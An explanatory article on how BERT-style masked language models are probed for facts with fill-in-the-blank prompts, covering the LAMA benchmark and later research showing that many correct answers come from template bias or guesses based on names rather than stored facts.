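# Factual recall in BERT-style models: where fill-in-the-blank questions fail and why

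## How a masked language model is asked for a fact

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in 2018. It learned by filling in words that had been hidden in a passage, using the words on either side. The models behind today's chatbots learn instead to continue a text from left to right. Models trained like BERT are called masked language models, and there are many related ones, including RoBERTa, ALBERT and ModernBERT.

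Predicting hidden words can also test factual knowledge. A network that restores the hidden last word of "Dante was born in Florence" has, in some sense, produced a fact. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test of some 51,000 questions, and much of the later research either builds on that collection or criticizes it. The network's answers are often right, often wrong but plausible, and occasionally not answers at all. Explaining the errors requires understanding how the network produces an answer, starting with how it learned.

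### Learning from hidden words

BERT is a transformer, a stack of layers in which each word's representation draws on those of the other words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained two sizes: BERT-base, with 12 layers and 110 million adjustable parameters, and BERT-large, with 24 layers and 340 million. They wanted the network to use the text on both sides of a word. But if information flows in both directions through several layers, information about a word can return to its own position through its neighbours, making the word trivial to predict. This is why they hid words during training.

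The procedure works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from the model's fixed vocabulary. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random. In their example, "my dog is hairy", the picked token is "hairy". Eight times out of ten, the network receives "my dog is [MASK]", where [MASK] is a special token marking the hidden position. One time in ten it receives a random word there ("my dog is apple"), and one time in ten it receives the original sentence. In all three cases, it is trained to predict "hairy". The last two cases are included because [MASK] does not occur in the tasks to which people later adapt the model, and a network trained to predict only at [MASK] would be poorly suited to them.

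The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the original token, so it is near zero for a confident right guess and large for a confident wrong one. The same formula applies to every hidden token, whether or not it states a fact, so "Florence" in a biography is treated the same way as "hairy" or "the". BERT can reproduce any birthplaces it has learned only because learning them made some hidden words easier to predict.

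The text came from BooksCorpus, a collection of books with 800 million words, and from English Wikipedia, with 2.5 billion, so about 3.3 billion words together. From Wikipedia Devlin and colleagues kept only the running text and dropped lists, tables and headers. A fact that Wikipedia gives only in a table therefore had to reach the network through a sentence somewhere else, or not at all. Training went over the whole collection about forty times, which at 15% a pass makes any given word a target roughly six times. (BERT also learned to tell whether one passage follows another. That task has no role in fact questions, and several later models drop it.)

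Fill-in-the-blank questions are unusually convenient for BERT because they have the same form as its training examples, so the model doesn't have to be adapted first. But BERT processed sequences of 128 tokens for nine-tenths of its training and 512 tokens for the rest, while a typical fact question has only about a dozen. The model therefore has to fill the blank with much less surrounding text than it usually had in training.

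BERT-style models are still widely used in 2026. Newer ones include ModernBERT, which Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) trained on 2 trillion tokens with 30% of them masked (*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*), and UltraBERT, which Park, Lee and Kang (2026) released in October (*UltraBERT*). *NeoMME* (2026) groups ModernBERT with its multilingual counterparts, EuroBERT and mmBERT. People use these models to search documents (often to find passages for a chatbot to read), classify text, filter training data for larger models and score outputs in reinforcement learning. The 2018 original also remains popular, with 41.8 million downloads of one version of BERT-base listed on Hugging Face's *BERT community* page.

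### From the question to a ranked list

Researchers usually start from a fact triple, which is a fact written as subject, relation and object: (Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, place of birth, Florence). For each relation someone writes a template, a sentence pattern with a place for the subject and a place for the object. Petroni and colleagues used "[S] was born in [O]" for birthplaces. Put the subject into the template and [MASK] in place of the object, and the result is a cloze prompt:

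> Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in [MASK].

The term "cloze" dates from the 1950s, when Wilson Taylor proposed measuring a text's readability by deleting words and having readers restore them. The gap doesn't have to come at the end. In "Patrick Oboya plays in [MASK] position", a masked language model can use the word after the gap, as well as those before it, to narrow the choice.

First, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, enough for common words but not for most surnames, so rarer names are split into pieces. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives the example "The native language of Jean Mara ##is is [MASK]", where the two hash signs mark a piece that continues the word before it. The actor Jean Marais enters the network as three tokens, none of which stands for him in particular. The tokenizer also adds a special token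 at the start of the sequence and another at the end.

Each token then becomes a vector, which in BERT-large is a list of 1,024 numbers. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one that distinguishes the first passage from the second if there are two. The initial vector for [MASK] is the same in every prompt apart from its position, so it contains no information about Conti or about being born. That information has to come from the other positions as the vectors pass through the 24 layers.

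What comes out at the masked position is a final vector $\mathbf{h}$. The output layer compares it with a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{W}_w \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_w)}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(\mathbf{W}_v \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_v)}$$

Here $w$ is the token whose probability we want, $V$ is the vocabulary, $\mathbf{W}_w$ is the learned output vector for $w$, and $b_w$ is a number specific to $w$ that does not depend on the prompt. The exponentials make every score positive, and the division makes the scores sum to one.

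This formula gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, including commas and verbs, because it doesn't restrict the answer to the kind of word the question calls for. The probabilities always sum to one, so the network can't abstain, even when it holds no information about the subject.

Sorting the tokens by probability gives the ranked list. Petroni and colleagues printed BERT-large's top five tokens for Conti, an Italian baroque composer, along with their log-probabilities. The last column gives the corresponding probabilities.

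| Rank | Filler | Log-probability | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rome | −1.8 | 17% |
| 2 | Florence | −1.8 | 17% |
| 3 | Naples | −1.9 | 15% |
| 4 | Milan | −2.4 | 9% |
| 5 | Bologna | −2.5 | 8% |

The conversion assumes natural logarithms, so that −1.8 becomes $e^{-1.8} \approx 0.165$. Petroni and colleagues do not name the base, but another of their examples makes the assumption fairly safe. For "The official language of Mauritius is [MASK]", the scores are −0.6 for English and −0.9 for French. In base two, these two answers would add up to 120%. In base ten, they would add up to 38%, and the fifth answer on the list would have a probability of one in ten million, which makes the remaining 62% hard to account for. Natural logarithms give 55% and 41%, which leaves a plausible remainder for the other answers.

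The correct answer for Conti is Florence. BERT-large puts about 65% of its probability on five Italian cities, so its output amounts to "somewhere in Italy". The top two scores look equal because of rounding, but they differ by less than two percentage points. Rome ranks first, so the question counts as a failure. If Florence had scored slightly higher than Rome, the same list of cities would have counted as a fact that BERT knows.

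The top answer has a much larger lead for some other prompts. For the prompt about where Adolphe Adam died, BERT-large gives the correct answer, Paris, a log-probability of −0.5, or 61%, and the second-ranked answer, London, 3%. A benchmark that scores only the top answer does not distinguish a lead this large from Florence's narrow one.

### How LAMA is built

Petroni and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research and University College London, named their collection LAMA, for LAnguage Model Analysis. In *Give Me the Facts!*, a 2023 survey of the field, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues counted 44 datasets proposed or used for such tests and called LAMA the most prominent of those for general knowledge. LAMA draws on four sources.

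The largest source is T-REx, a set of triples from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. An automatic procedure matched these triples to Wikipedia sentences that express them, with a reported accuracy of 97.8%. LAMA takes 41 relations from T-REx and at most 1,000 facts for each, for a total of 34,039 questions. Google-RE is smaller and cleaner. People extracted its facts from Wikipedia by hand, and LAMA uses 5,527 of them, about places of birth, dates of birth and places of death. For both sources, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation.

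ConceptNet supplies 11,458 common-sense items, such as "Ravens can [MASK]", with the accepted answer "fly". Each prompt is an existing sentence that contains both subject and object, with the object masked, rather than a filled-in template. The last source, SQuAD, is a collection of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. The team chose 305 questions that make sense without the passage and rewrote them by hand. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by [MASK]".

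LAMA includes only facts whose object is a single token. Predicting an answer of several tokens requires a method for filling several gaps together, and Petroni and colleagues thought the settings of any such method would obscure the knowledge they were trying to measure. This restriction also excludes most of the world's names, a limitation that later researchers took up. LAMA also restricts the list of possible answers, because it compares language models with vocabularies of very different sizes. BERT's has about 30,000 tokens, while that of ELMo, a slightly older model, has about 800,000. Ranking the correct answer first is harder when there are more candidates, so every model ranks only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies share, with capital and lowercase letters kept distinct.

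The measure is precision at k, or P@k. A question scores 1 if the accepted answer is among the first k on the ranked list and 0 otherwise, so the Conti prompt scores 0 at P@1 and 1 at P@2. (Poerner and colleagues prefer the name Hits@k because "precision" means something different in information retrieval.) If the data contain several true objects for one subject, the others are removed from the list before scoring so that they cannot push down the one being tested. Scores are averaged within each relation and then across relations, so a relation with 200 questions counts as much as one with 1,000.

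### What BERT-large scored

The table gives P@1 in per cent. The relation extractor is a conventional system for pulling facts out of text.

| Source | Questions | Frequency baseline | Relation extractor, with help | BERT-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-REx, all 41 relations | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| – one-to-one (2 relations) | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| – many-to-one (23) | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
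| – many-to-many (16) | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
| Google-RE, birthplace | 2,937 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 16.1 |
| Google-RE, birth date | 1,825 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Google-RE, place of death | 765 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 14.0 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | – | 17.4 |

In a one-to-one relation, each subject has its own object, as with countries and their capitals. In a many-to-one relation, many subjects share an object, as with people and their birth cities. In a many-to-many relation, a subject can also have several objects. Kenya, for example, has diplomatic relations with many countries, each of which has relations with many others.

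BERT scored far higher than the other language models in the comparison. On T-REx, the best of the others, Transformer-XL, scored 18.3. A version of ELMo trained on 5.5 billion words, more than BERT, scored only 7.1, so the size of the training text doesn't fully explain BERT's lead. BERT-base scored 31.1, about a point below BERT-large, with a third of the parameters.

Much of the later criticism starts from the frequency baseline, which ignores the subject of the question. For every question about a given relation, it returns the same ranking of the relation's objects, ordered by how often they occur. At P@1, its answer is therefore always the most common object (later papers call this the majority baseline). The counts come from the test data itself, which no real system could use because it contains the answers. Petroni and colleagues present the baseline's score as a ceiling for any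 model that always gives the same answers for a relation.

BERT-large scores 32.3 on T-REx, about ten points above the ceiling for a constant answer. This lead is real but much smaller than the bare score suggests, and it varies widely by relation. On one-to-one relations, where a constant answer is nearly useless, BERT-large is right three times in four. On many-to-many relations it beats the constant answer by 2.3 points, and on birth dates it does slightly worse than naming the same date for everyone would. Answers that depend on the subject and a template that tends to bring up the same few popular answers can produce similar T-REx totals, so the total alone is not enough to distinguish them. These results don't prove that BERT answers without regard to the subject.

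### "Competitive" with a knowledge base, and a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues concluded from these results that BERT-large holds relational knowledge comparable to that of a knowledge base extracted from text by an off-the-shelf system, a claim that made the paper famous. A knowledge base is a database of triples, and building one automatically takes a chain of tools, in which each tool's mistakes carry over to the next. A language model that could replace the whole chain would save considerable work, since there would be no schema to design and no examples to label.

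The comparison favored the extractor in some ways. It received sentences known to express the test facts. It also had an oracle for entity linking, the step that decides which person or place a name refers to. If the extractor found any relation of the right type in a sentence, the oracle matched it to the right subject and object, even when the extractor had got those wrong. The extractor scored 33.8 on T-REx with the oracle, but only 6.1 with simple string matching instead. BERT-large scored 32.3 without being given any sentences. On Google-RE, BERT-large scored 10.5 and the extractor with the oracle scored 7.6.

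Still, the two systems described as "comparable" perform quite differently by relation type. BERT-large scores 64 points higher than the extractor on one-to-one relations and 12 points lower on many-to-many relations. Only two of the 41 relations are one-to-one, but averaging by relation gives them more weight than their 937 questions would. Across the other 39, BERT-large averages about 30 and the extractor about 35. The extractor is also a modest baseline, missing two-thirds of the facts even when given the relevant sentences. Matching it leaves BERT far short of a curated resource such as Wikidata, the source of the answer key.

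On the SQuAD questions, BERT-large scored 17.4, while DrQA, a question-answering system that looks up Wikipedia articles and then extracts the answer from them, scored 37.5. The gap narrows if an answer anywhere in the top ten counts, with BERT-large at 57.1 and DrQA at 63.5. The accepted object also often ranks high on T-REx, where it is in BERT-large's top ten about 60% of the time and in its top hundred about 80% of the time. Petroni and colleagues point out that a system built on top of BERT could use a correct answer that ranks high but not first. That is fair, although the top ten for a birthplace question may be little more than a list of large cities in the right country.

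Petroni and colleagues also saw that, for some relations, other templates did better or worse than the one they used. They concluded that LAMA measures "a lower bound for what language models know", since BERT might give a fact under one wording that it fails to give under another. They compared this to querying an ordinary database, where a user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing if the relation is stored as "works-for", however complete the data.

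This argument is sound as far as wording is concerned, but whether the score is a lower bound on knowledge depends on what counts as knowing. The paper defines a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the masked object in a sentence that expresses the fact. Under that definition, every correct answer counts as knowledge, so a poor template can only lead to an undercount. A stricter definition would take into account how the model arrived at the answer, and might exclude some of the correct answers.

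Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT's good results on Google-RE do not mean it reaches the answers "for the right reasons". BERT had very probably seen the Google-RE sentences, which come from Wikipedia, but it might have learned only which objects tend to occur near which subjects. Such an association can produce the right city even if the model has not stored that the person was born there, rather than worked or died there. Their correlations are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. BERT-large did better when the object was frequent in the training text, but its performance showed no such link with the frequency of the subject.

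Conti's Italian-sounding name in front of "was born in" may be enough for the model to predict Rome, Florence and Naples, even if it has stored nothing about the man himself. Florence was less than two percentage points of probability away from counting as a known fact. Across 51,000 questions, some near-ties like this will have gone to the correct answer. LAMA's scores are a lower bound in the stricter sense only if lucky guesses like these raise them less than badly chosen templates lower them, and the 2019 experiments did not measure either effect.

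## Wrong answers of the right kind: guessing from the template and the name

BERT-large completes "JDK is developed by [MASK]" with IBM. The JDK is a kit for programming in Java, and the accepted answer is Oracle, which is not among the model's top five answers. Those are IBM (14%), Intel (10%), Microsoft (8%), HP and Nokia (3% each). For "iPod Touch is produced by [MASK]", the model's top answer, Apple, is correct, but it gets only 20%, compared with 18% for Nokia and 14% for Sony. Both lists consist of large technology companies, and both include Intel and Nokia.

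Petroni and colleagues noticed that BERT-large generally predicts an object of the correct type even when the object is wrong. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured this on the T-REx part of LAMA. They found that 68% of BERT-large's answers had the right type but only about 30% were correct, so more than a third of its answers had the right type but were wrong. For RoBERTa-large, 51% had the right type and 24% were correct.

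BERT-large could produce the JDK list without any stored fact about the JDK, just as it could produce the Italian cities for Conti. The words "is developed by" make a company a likely answer and favour some companies over others, whatever the product, and the name may add a hint. Most of the early criticism of LAMA is about how much of BERT's score comes from the template, how much from the name, and how much from stored facts.

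### What the template contributes

Cao and colleagues measured how much the template alone influences the answer by removing the subject. They gave BERT-large the prompt "[MASK] was born in [MASK]" and read the probabilities at the second mask. Because the prompt names no one, any preference among cities must come from the template. Researchers call this preference prompt bias, and it can be extreme. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) prompted BERT-base for a religion without naming a subject, and it predicted "Christian" with a probability of about 90%.

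Cao and colleagues then compared BERT-large's answers to the template alone with its answers when the subjects were filled in. For each relation, they measured the correlation between the two distributions of answers. It exceeded 0.6 in more than half of the relations. This held for Petroni's hand-written templates, templates mined from text and templates found by automatic search.

LAMA's own answers are lopsided, so a preference for popular answers could simply be correct there. To rule this out, the team built a second dataset from Wikidata, called WIKI-UNI. It has the same 41 relations and about 70,000 facts, but within each relation every answer is correct equally often. To get there, they found the median number of facts per object, dropped the objects below it and sampled that many facts for each of the others. A model that retrieves facts should spread its answers out when the correct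 answers spread out. BERT-large hardly did:

| Per cent, averaged over relations | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions whose correct answer is the most common one | 22.0 | 1.7 |
| Questions whose correct answer is among the five most common | 48.0 | 7.8 |
| Questions for which BERT-large gives its own most common answer | 31.1 | 27.1 |
| Questions for which it gives one of its five most common answers | 57.9 | 52.2 |
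| P@1 | 30.4 | 16.5 |

On WIKI-UNI, five answers per relation make up over half of BERT-large's answers, although the five most common correct answers cover less than 8% of the questions. BERT-large's answer distributions on the two datasets correlate above 0.8 in more than half of the relations, and RoBERTa-large's correlate above 0.9 in most of them.

From this, Cao and colleagues concluded that LAMA scores mainly measure how well the answers a template makes likely match the dataset by chance. They call this "guided guessing", in which the model samples from those likely answers and the subject has only a moderate influence.

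The measurements are convincing, but they don't fully support the conclusion. A constant answer would score at most 22.0 on LAMA and 1.7 on WIKI-UNI, so BERT-large's lead over it is about 8 points on LAMA and almost 15 on WIKI-UNI. If BERT-large's answers came mostly from the template, that lead should have shrunk on WIKI-UNI. The correlations are also based on totals, so they show that BERT-large answers "London" too often overall, but not whether it does so for the right people. And some of the fall from 30.4 on LAMA to 16.5 on WIKI-UNI may be unrelated to templates. LAMA's facts all come with a matching Wikipedia sentence, while WIKI-UNI's come straight from Wikidata, so some of them may never have appeared in the training text.

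Xu and colleagues tested this more directly by answering every question with the word the model ranks highest when it sees the template without a subject. With the hand-written templates and BERT-base, this scored 5.2% on LAMA, against 37.1% when the model received the subjects and chose from a list of suitable answers. Always giving the dataset's most common answer would score closer to 22%, so the top-ranked word for a hand-written template is usually a different one. Prompts that a program had tuned on similar facts scored up to 16.5% without the subjects. The criticism that a good score reflects a lucky fit therefore applies much more to tuned prompts than to Petroni's.

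Cao and colleagues do have evidence that a better-scoring template need not express the relation any better. They measured how far the template's preferences lie from LAMA's actual answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

and is zero when they are identical. The hand-written templates had a divergence of 12.27 and a P@1 of 30.4. The mined ones had 10.40 and 39.5, and the automatically searched ones 10.27 and 40.4. Three averages are thin evidence for a law, but single relations make the point better. For the place where a person worked, "[S] used to work in [O]" scores 11.0, while "[S] was born in [O]" scores 40.3. The second template asks about something else entirely, and it wins because its favourite cities are much closer to LAMA's answers (the divergence drops from 19.07 to 2.21).

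Grammar helps explain another of their examples. For citizenship, the template "[S] is [O] citizen" scores 0.0 and "[S] returned to [O]" scores 43.6. The accepted answers are country names, and "is Japan citizen" is not English. A model trained on ordinary text would put "Japanese" there, so the new template fixes the grammar as well as fitting the answers better.

### Separating the template from the subject

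The probabilities the model assigns to answers from the template alone are a prior, or what one would expect before seeing the evidence, which here is the subject. A single ranked list mixes the effects of the two, but running the prompt once without the subject and once with it separates them. The two people and all the numbers in the example below are invented.

| Filler for "… was born in [MASK]" | No subject | Edwin Harcastle | Ratio | Livia Morandelli | Ratio |
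| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London | 12% | 18% | 1.5 | 3% | 0.25 |
| Paris | 8% | 4% | 0.5 | 4% | 0.5 |
| Rome | 2% | 0.5% | 0.25 | 20% | 10 |
| Florence | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2 | 6% | 12 |

The ratio is $P(\text{object} \mid \text{template, subject})$ divided by $P(\text{object} \mid \text{template})$. The two top answers have nearly the same probability, 18% for London and 20% for Rome, and you can't tell from the ranked lists that they came about differently. But the template alone accounts for two-thirds of London's probability, so the model's answer for Harcastle is mostly prior. The template accounts for only a tenth of Rome's probability, and the rest comes from adding Morandelli's name.

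No text mentions Livia Morandelli, so the whole tenfold increase must come from the form of the name. A large ratio shows that the subject changed the answer, but not whether the model recalled a stored birthplace or guessed from an Italian-looking surname.

Xu and colleagues turned the same comparison into a correction. They take the final vector at the masked position, $\mathbf{h}_s$, and subtract the vector $\mathbf{h}_0$ that the template produces with a mask in place of the subject. Since the output layer scores a word $w$ as $\mathbf{W}_w \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_w$, the corrected score is

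$$\mathbf{W}_w \cdot (\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_0) + b_w = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{template, subject})}{P(w \mid \text{template})} + b_w + c$$

where $c$ is the same for every word. The correction therefore ranks words by the logarithm of the ratio in the table, apart from the fixed preference $b_w$ for each word.

Removing prompt bias corrects some of BERT-base's answers. For the religion of Albanians, the answer changes from "Christian" to the accepted "Muslim", and for the ice-hockey goalkeeper Vladislav Tretiak, from "midfielder" to "goaltender". For the developer of iChat, an Apple program, it changes from "Intel" to "Apple", and for Digital Negative, an Adobe image format, from "Intel" to "Adobe". In these cases the network had stored some information about the subject, but prompt bias kept it from producing the right answer. Xu and colleagues report gains of up to ten points in fact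 retrieval.

On LAMA, the correction lowers the score of every kind of prompt, by up to 16.7 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to the removal of unearned points, which probably explains most of it. But the invented table shows that the correction can also discard useful information from the prior. Ranking by ratio changes Morandelli's birthplace from Rome to Florence, though Rome, as the larger city, is the better guess when one knows only that the name is Italian.

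### Why worked examples and retrieved text help

If a template leaves the type of answer unclear, showing the model a few completed questions should help. Cao and colleagues put ten randomly chosen facts of the same relation before each question, as in "Obama was born in Hawaii" before "Steve Jobs was born in [MASK]", and excluded any that contained the correct answer. P@1 rose from 30.4 to 36.2. About 11.8% of the questions went from wrong to right, and 5.9% went from right to wrong.

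The examples taught BERT-large what type of answer to give, such as a city for a birthplace, but had almost no effect on how it ranked answers within that type. The team defined the type as the most specific Wikidata category that covers more than 80% of a relation's objects, then ranked the correct answer only against other candidates of that type. With the examples, its rank rose for 33% of the questions, stayed the same for 35% and fell for 31%, which is what shuffling the candidates would produce. The mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank) moved from 0.491 to 0.494.

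The results for individual relations show the same pattern. On citizenship, whose template is ungrammatical, the examples raised P@1 by 43 points and the share of answers with the right type by 84 points. Every answer they corrected had previously been of the wrong type. On birthplaces, where more answers already had the right type, P@1 fell by 6 points. Examples can therefore lower accuracy when the template already makes the expected type clear.

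Retrieved text helps in a different way. The team used a search system to find a Wikipedia paragraph for each question and put it before the prompt, which raised P@1 from 30.4 to 41.4. The paragraph contained the answer for 45% of the questions, and on those P@1 rose from 34.8 to 64.1. On the rest it fell from 25.4 to 23.3. BERT-large was copying the answer from the paragraph, or at least finding it there, and a relevant paragraph without the answer didn't help it recall anything.

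When Cao and colleagues masked the answer inside the paragraph, P@1 still reached 35.7, preserving about half of the original gain. They then checked whether BERT-large could restore the masked answer from the rest of the paragraph. For the 60% of questions where it could, the full paragraph had raised P@1 from 39.6 to 60.8. For the others, P@1 had risen from 28.8 to 35.8. They call the first case implicit leakage, because the paragraph determines the answer without stating it. For RoBERTa-large, masking the answer removed nearly the whole gain (P@1 was 23.7 without a paragraph, 31.4 with one, and 24.4 with the answer masked). These results count against the idea that background text helps the model recall facts it already holds, but not against retrieval as a remedy, since the purpose of retrieval is to supply a passage that contains the answer.

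### Guessing from the name

The template can't explain why BERT-large does ten times better than a constant answer on WIKI-UNI. The subject must contribute something, and the simplest candidate is the form of its name. *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019), the first version of the E-BERT paper, illustrates this with a friend at a quiz who is asked for the native languages of two French actors. The friend correctly answers French for Jean Marais but guesses Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, scoring 50% by going on the names without knowing anything about either man.

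BERT-base gives exactly these two answers. For two more French actors, Orane Demazis and Kad Merad, it gives Albanian and Kurdish.

Poerner and colleagues wrote two filters to remove questions that a name alone could answer. The first deletes a question if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". It removed 81% of the questions about manufacturers and 75% of those about what something is named after. The second, for questions about people, puts each part of the person's name into its own prompt, such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: [MASK]". For birthplaces the blank is for a city instead, and for nationalities, a country. If the correct answer to the original question is among BERT's top three predictions, the filter deletes the question. This filter removed 58% of the questions about native languages, 56% of those about nationality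 and 23% of those about birthplaces in T-REx.

The questions that remain form LAMA-UHN, for "UnHelpful Names". BERT's mean P@1 is 5 to 10 points lower on it than on the original. Averages over all relations hide much larger drops, because many relations lose few questions or none. These are the results for BERT-large on some of the relations that the filters hit hardest:

| Relation | Questions before | P@1 before | Questions after | P@1 after |
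| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native language | 977 | 78.2 | 415 | 58.6 |
| Place of birth (T-REx) | 944 | 22.2 | 728 | 11.7 |
| Place of birth (Google-RE) | 2,937 | 16.1 | 2,451 | 7.2 |
| Manufacturer | 982 | 87.5 | 191 | 40.8 |
| Named after | 645 | 45.1 | 160 | 4.4 |

These figures imply that BERT-large got about 93% of the native-language questions deleted by the filters right, compared with 59% of those the filters kept. For Google-RE birthplaces, it got 61% of the deleted questions right, compared with 7% of the rest.

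The contrast somewhat exaggerates the amount of guessing. The filters delete a question whenever the name points to the right answer, so they would delete the one about Jean Marais even if BERT had memorized every detail of his life. Poerner and colleagues say only that a correct answer to such a question is insufficient evidence of knowledge. The filters also miss some questions that the name helps answer, because it can hint at an answer that BERT ranks fourth. A correct answer on LAMA-UHN is better evidence of a stored fact than one on LAMA, but the difference between the two scores does not measure how many answers BERT guessed.

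E-BERT, the remedy that the same paper proposes, helps to show what the name was doing. A separate system called Wikipedia2Vec has learned one vector for each Wikipedia page from the surrounding text and the links between pages. Poerner and colleagues fitted a matrix $\mathbf{M}$ that turns these vectors into the kind BERT takes as input. For all words $x$ that both systems have in their vocabularies, the matrix minimizes the average of

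$$\| \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{f}(x) - \mathbf{e}(x) \|^2$$

where $\mathbf{f}(x)$ is the Wikipedia2Vec vector for the word and $\mathbf{e}(x)$ is BERT's. Then they applied the same matrix to the vectors for pages, so that a single vector for the actor could replace the pieces "Jean", "Mara" and "##is". BERT itself stayed unchanged.

With this substitution, the model answers "French" for all four actors. BERT-base's score on the native-language questions in LAMA-UHN rises from 45.8 to 81.9. But on the original LAMA questions, its score falls from 85.6 to 41.6 for manufacturers and from 61.6 to 8.8 for "named after". Removing the name removes misleading hints but also useful ones, such as the "Fiat" in "Fiat Multipla". A version that supplies both the page's vector and the written name recovers most of the loss on manufacturers (74.6) and keeps most of the gain on native languages (74.7). E-BERT's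 improvement is weak evidence of what BERT had memorized, though, because the additional information comes from Wikipedia2Vec.

The exact form of a name can change the model's answer even when the person or country is well known. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, replaced the subjects in LAMA with up to five alternative names from Wikidata. BERT-large gives Washington as the capital of "the U.S." and Chicago as the capital of "America". It gives Berlin as the birthplace of "Einstein" and Vienna as the birthplace of "Albert Einstein" (the correct answer is Ulm). On average, fewer than 40% of its answers stayed the same under all the names. Some changes are unsurprising because the alternative name is obscure, such as "Cathay" for China. But "America" is a common name, and if the network stored facts under the country rather than under the word,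 it should have given the same capital for "America" and "the U.S."

### When a guess from the name fails

One could reply that guessing from names is a good way to be right, and Poerner and colleagues grant that it is "a useful ability in its own right". Most people in an encyclopedia who are called Jean and have a French surname do speak French, and a model that has picked this up from its training text has learned something true about the world.

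Research on names partly supports the reply. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, compared twelve methods of predicting a person's nationality, from among 99, using only the name. Spelling and endings provide some evidence of nationality. The ending "-ovich", for instance, is typical of Slavic languages. Large language models did best, and when they got the nationality wrong, they often still got the region right. Smaller models, including a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, more often chose a nationality from the wrong region and favoured the most common nationalities. Inoshita also cites an evaluation in which a commercial name classifier got 19.5% of nationalities wrong.

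Some of those errors are unavoidable. "Lee" is common in Korea, China and the English-speaking world, families migrate, and nobody can reliably tell an Argentine from a Uruguayan by name. Even when a name suggests Italy, it rarely favours Florence over Rome, which is one reason that, with the name filter applied, BERT-large gets only 7% of the Google-RE birthplaces right.

A model that guesses people's native language from their names is wrong about exactly those who don't fit the pattern, such as Ceccaldi and Merad, whose names suggest a different native language. Looking up a fact is most valuable in these cases, because a reader could have guessed the typical ones unaided. Accuracy on a benchmark full of typical cases therefore overstates how useful the model would be as a reference work, even if every correct guess rests on a reliable pattern.

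Other language models also guess this way. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes a prompt saying that a man named Li Wei lives in Russia. Mistral-7B, a left-to-right model like those behind chatbots, ignored this and answered based on the origin of the name. That is a single example. *NameBERT* (2026) reports a larger test in which the names are the answers, using 1,041 factual questions. GPT-4o got 33.6% of them right. Its wrong names had much the same mix of ethnic origins as the correct ones, so its errors were also mostly plausible, at least in aggregate, and it wasn't simply substituting English names for the ones it failed to recall.

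### Telling recall from guesswork

Researchers have gone further in separating the sources of a correct answer in left-to-right models. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) begins with the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model that answers "Sweden" may have stored the fact, or its answer may be a guess based on the Swedish-sounding name. The researchers used a series of tests to sort the answers of GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2.

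An answer must first be of the right type, which excludes continuations such as "the", and then be stable across wordings of the question. The team calls an answer guesswork if it appears among the top three for only one wording, and confident if it does so for at least five. A confident answer counts as recall if it is correct, if the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 1,000 views (a stand-in for how often the training text mentions the subject), and if three filters find no shortcut. Two of the filters come from Poerner and colleagues. One checks whether the subject's name contains the answer, and the other checks where the name is common. The third follows Cao's work on templates and replaces the subject with "he", "she" or "it" to see whether the answer still appears.

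To get answers that certainly come from shortcuts, Saynova and colleagues took invented subjects from a fantasy name generator and checked that Wikidata has no entry for them. GPT-2 XL makes Hirashima Hideyoshi a citizen of Japan and Olre Hellspirit a native of Hell, apparently because of their names. It makes Balo Windhair a citizen of Canada, which the template explains. The team collected 8,352 such answers from GPT-2 XL, each stable across at least five wordings. The model can therefore be consistent about people who do not exist, which weakens consistency as a sign of knowledge.

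They also re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had used to study where GPT-2 XL stores factual information. Those researchers had assumed that a correct answer means the model recalled the fact. The filters found a possible shortcut for 510 of the facts: the template in 335 cases, the name in 155 and both in 20.

The distinction also shows up inside the network. In a method called causal tracing, researchers scramble the subject's vectors so that the answer becomes less probable, then restore one internal state at a time and measure how much of the probability returns. For recalled facts, the middle layers at the last token of the subject mattered most. For shortcuts, no single position stood out, and for guesswork, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. A mixture with about a third of each produced nearly the same pattern as recall alone, so an average over correct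 answers can make a model appear to be recalling facts when two-thirds of the sample is shortcuts and guesswork. A small classifier trained on these traces had to distinguish these three categories and a fourth, ordinary text with no fact to complete. It was right between 72% and 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

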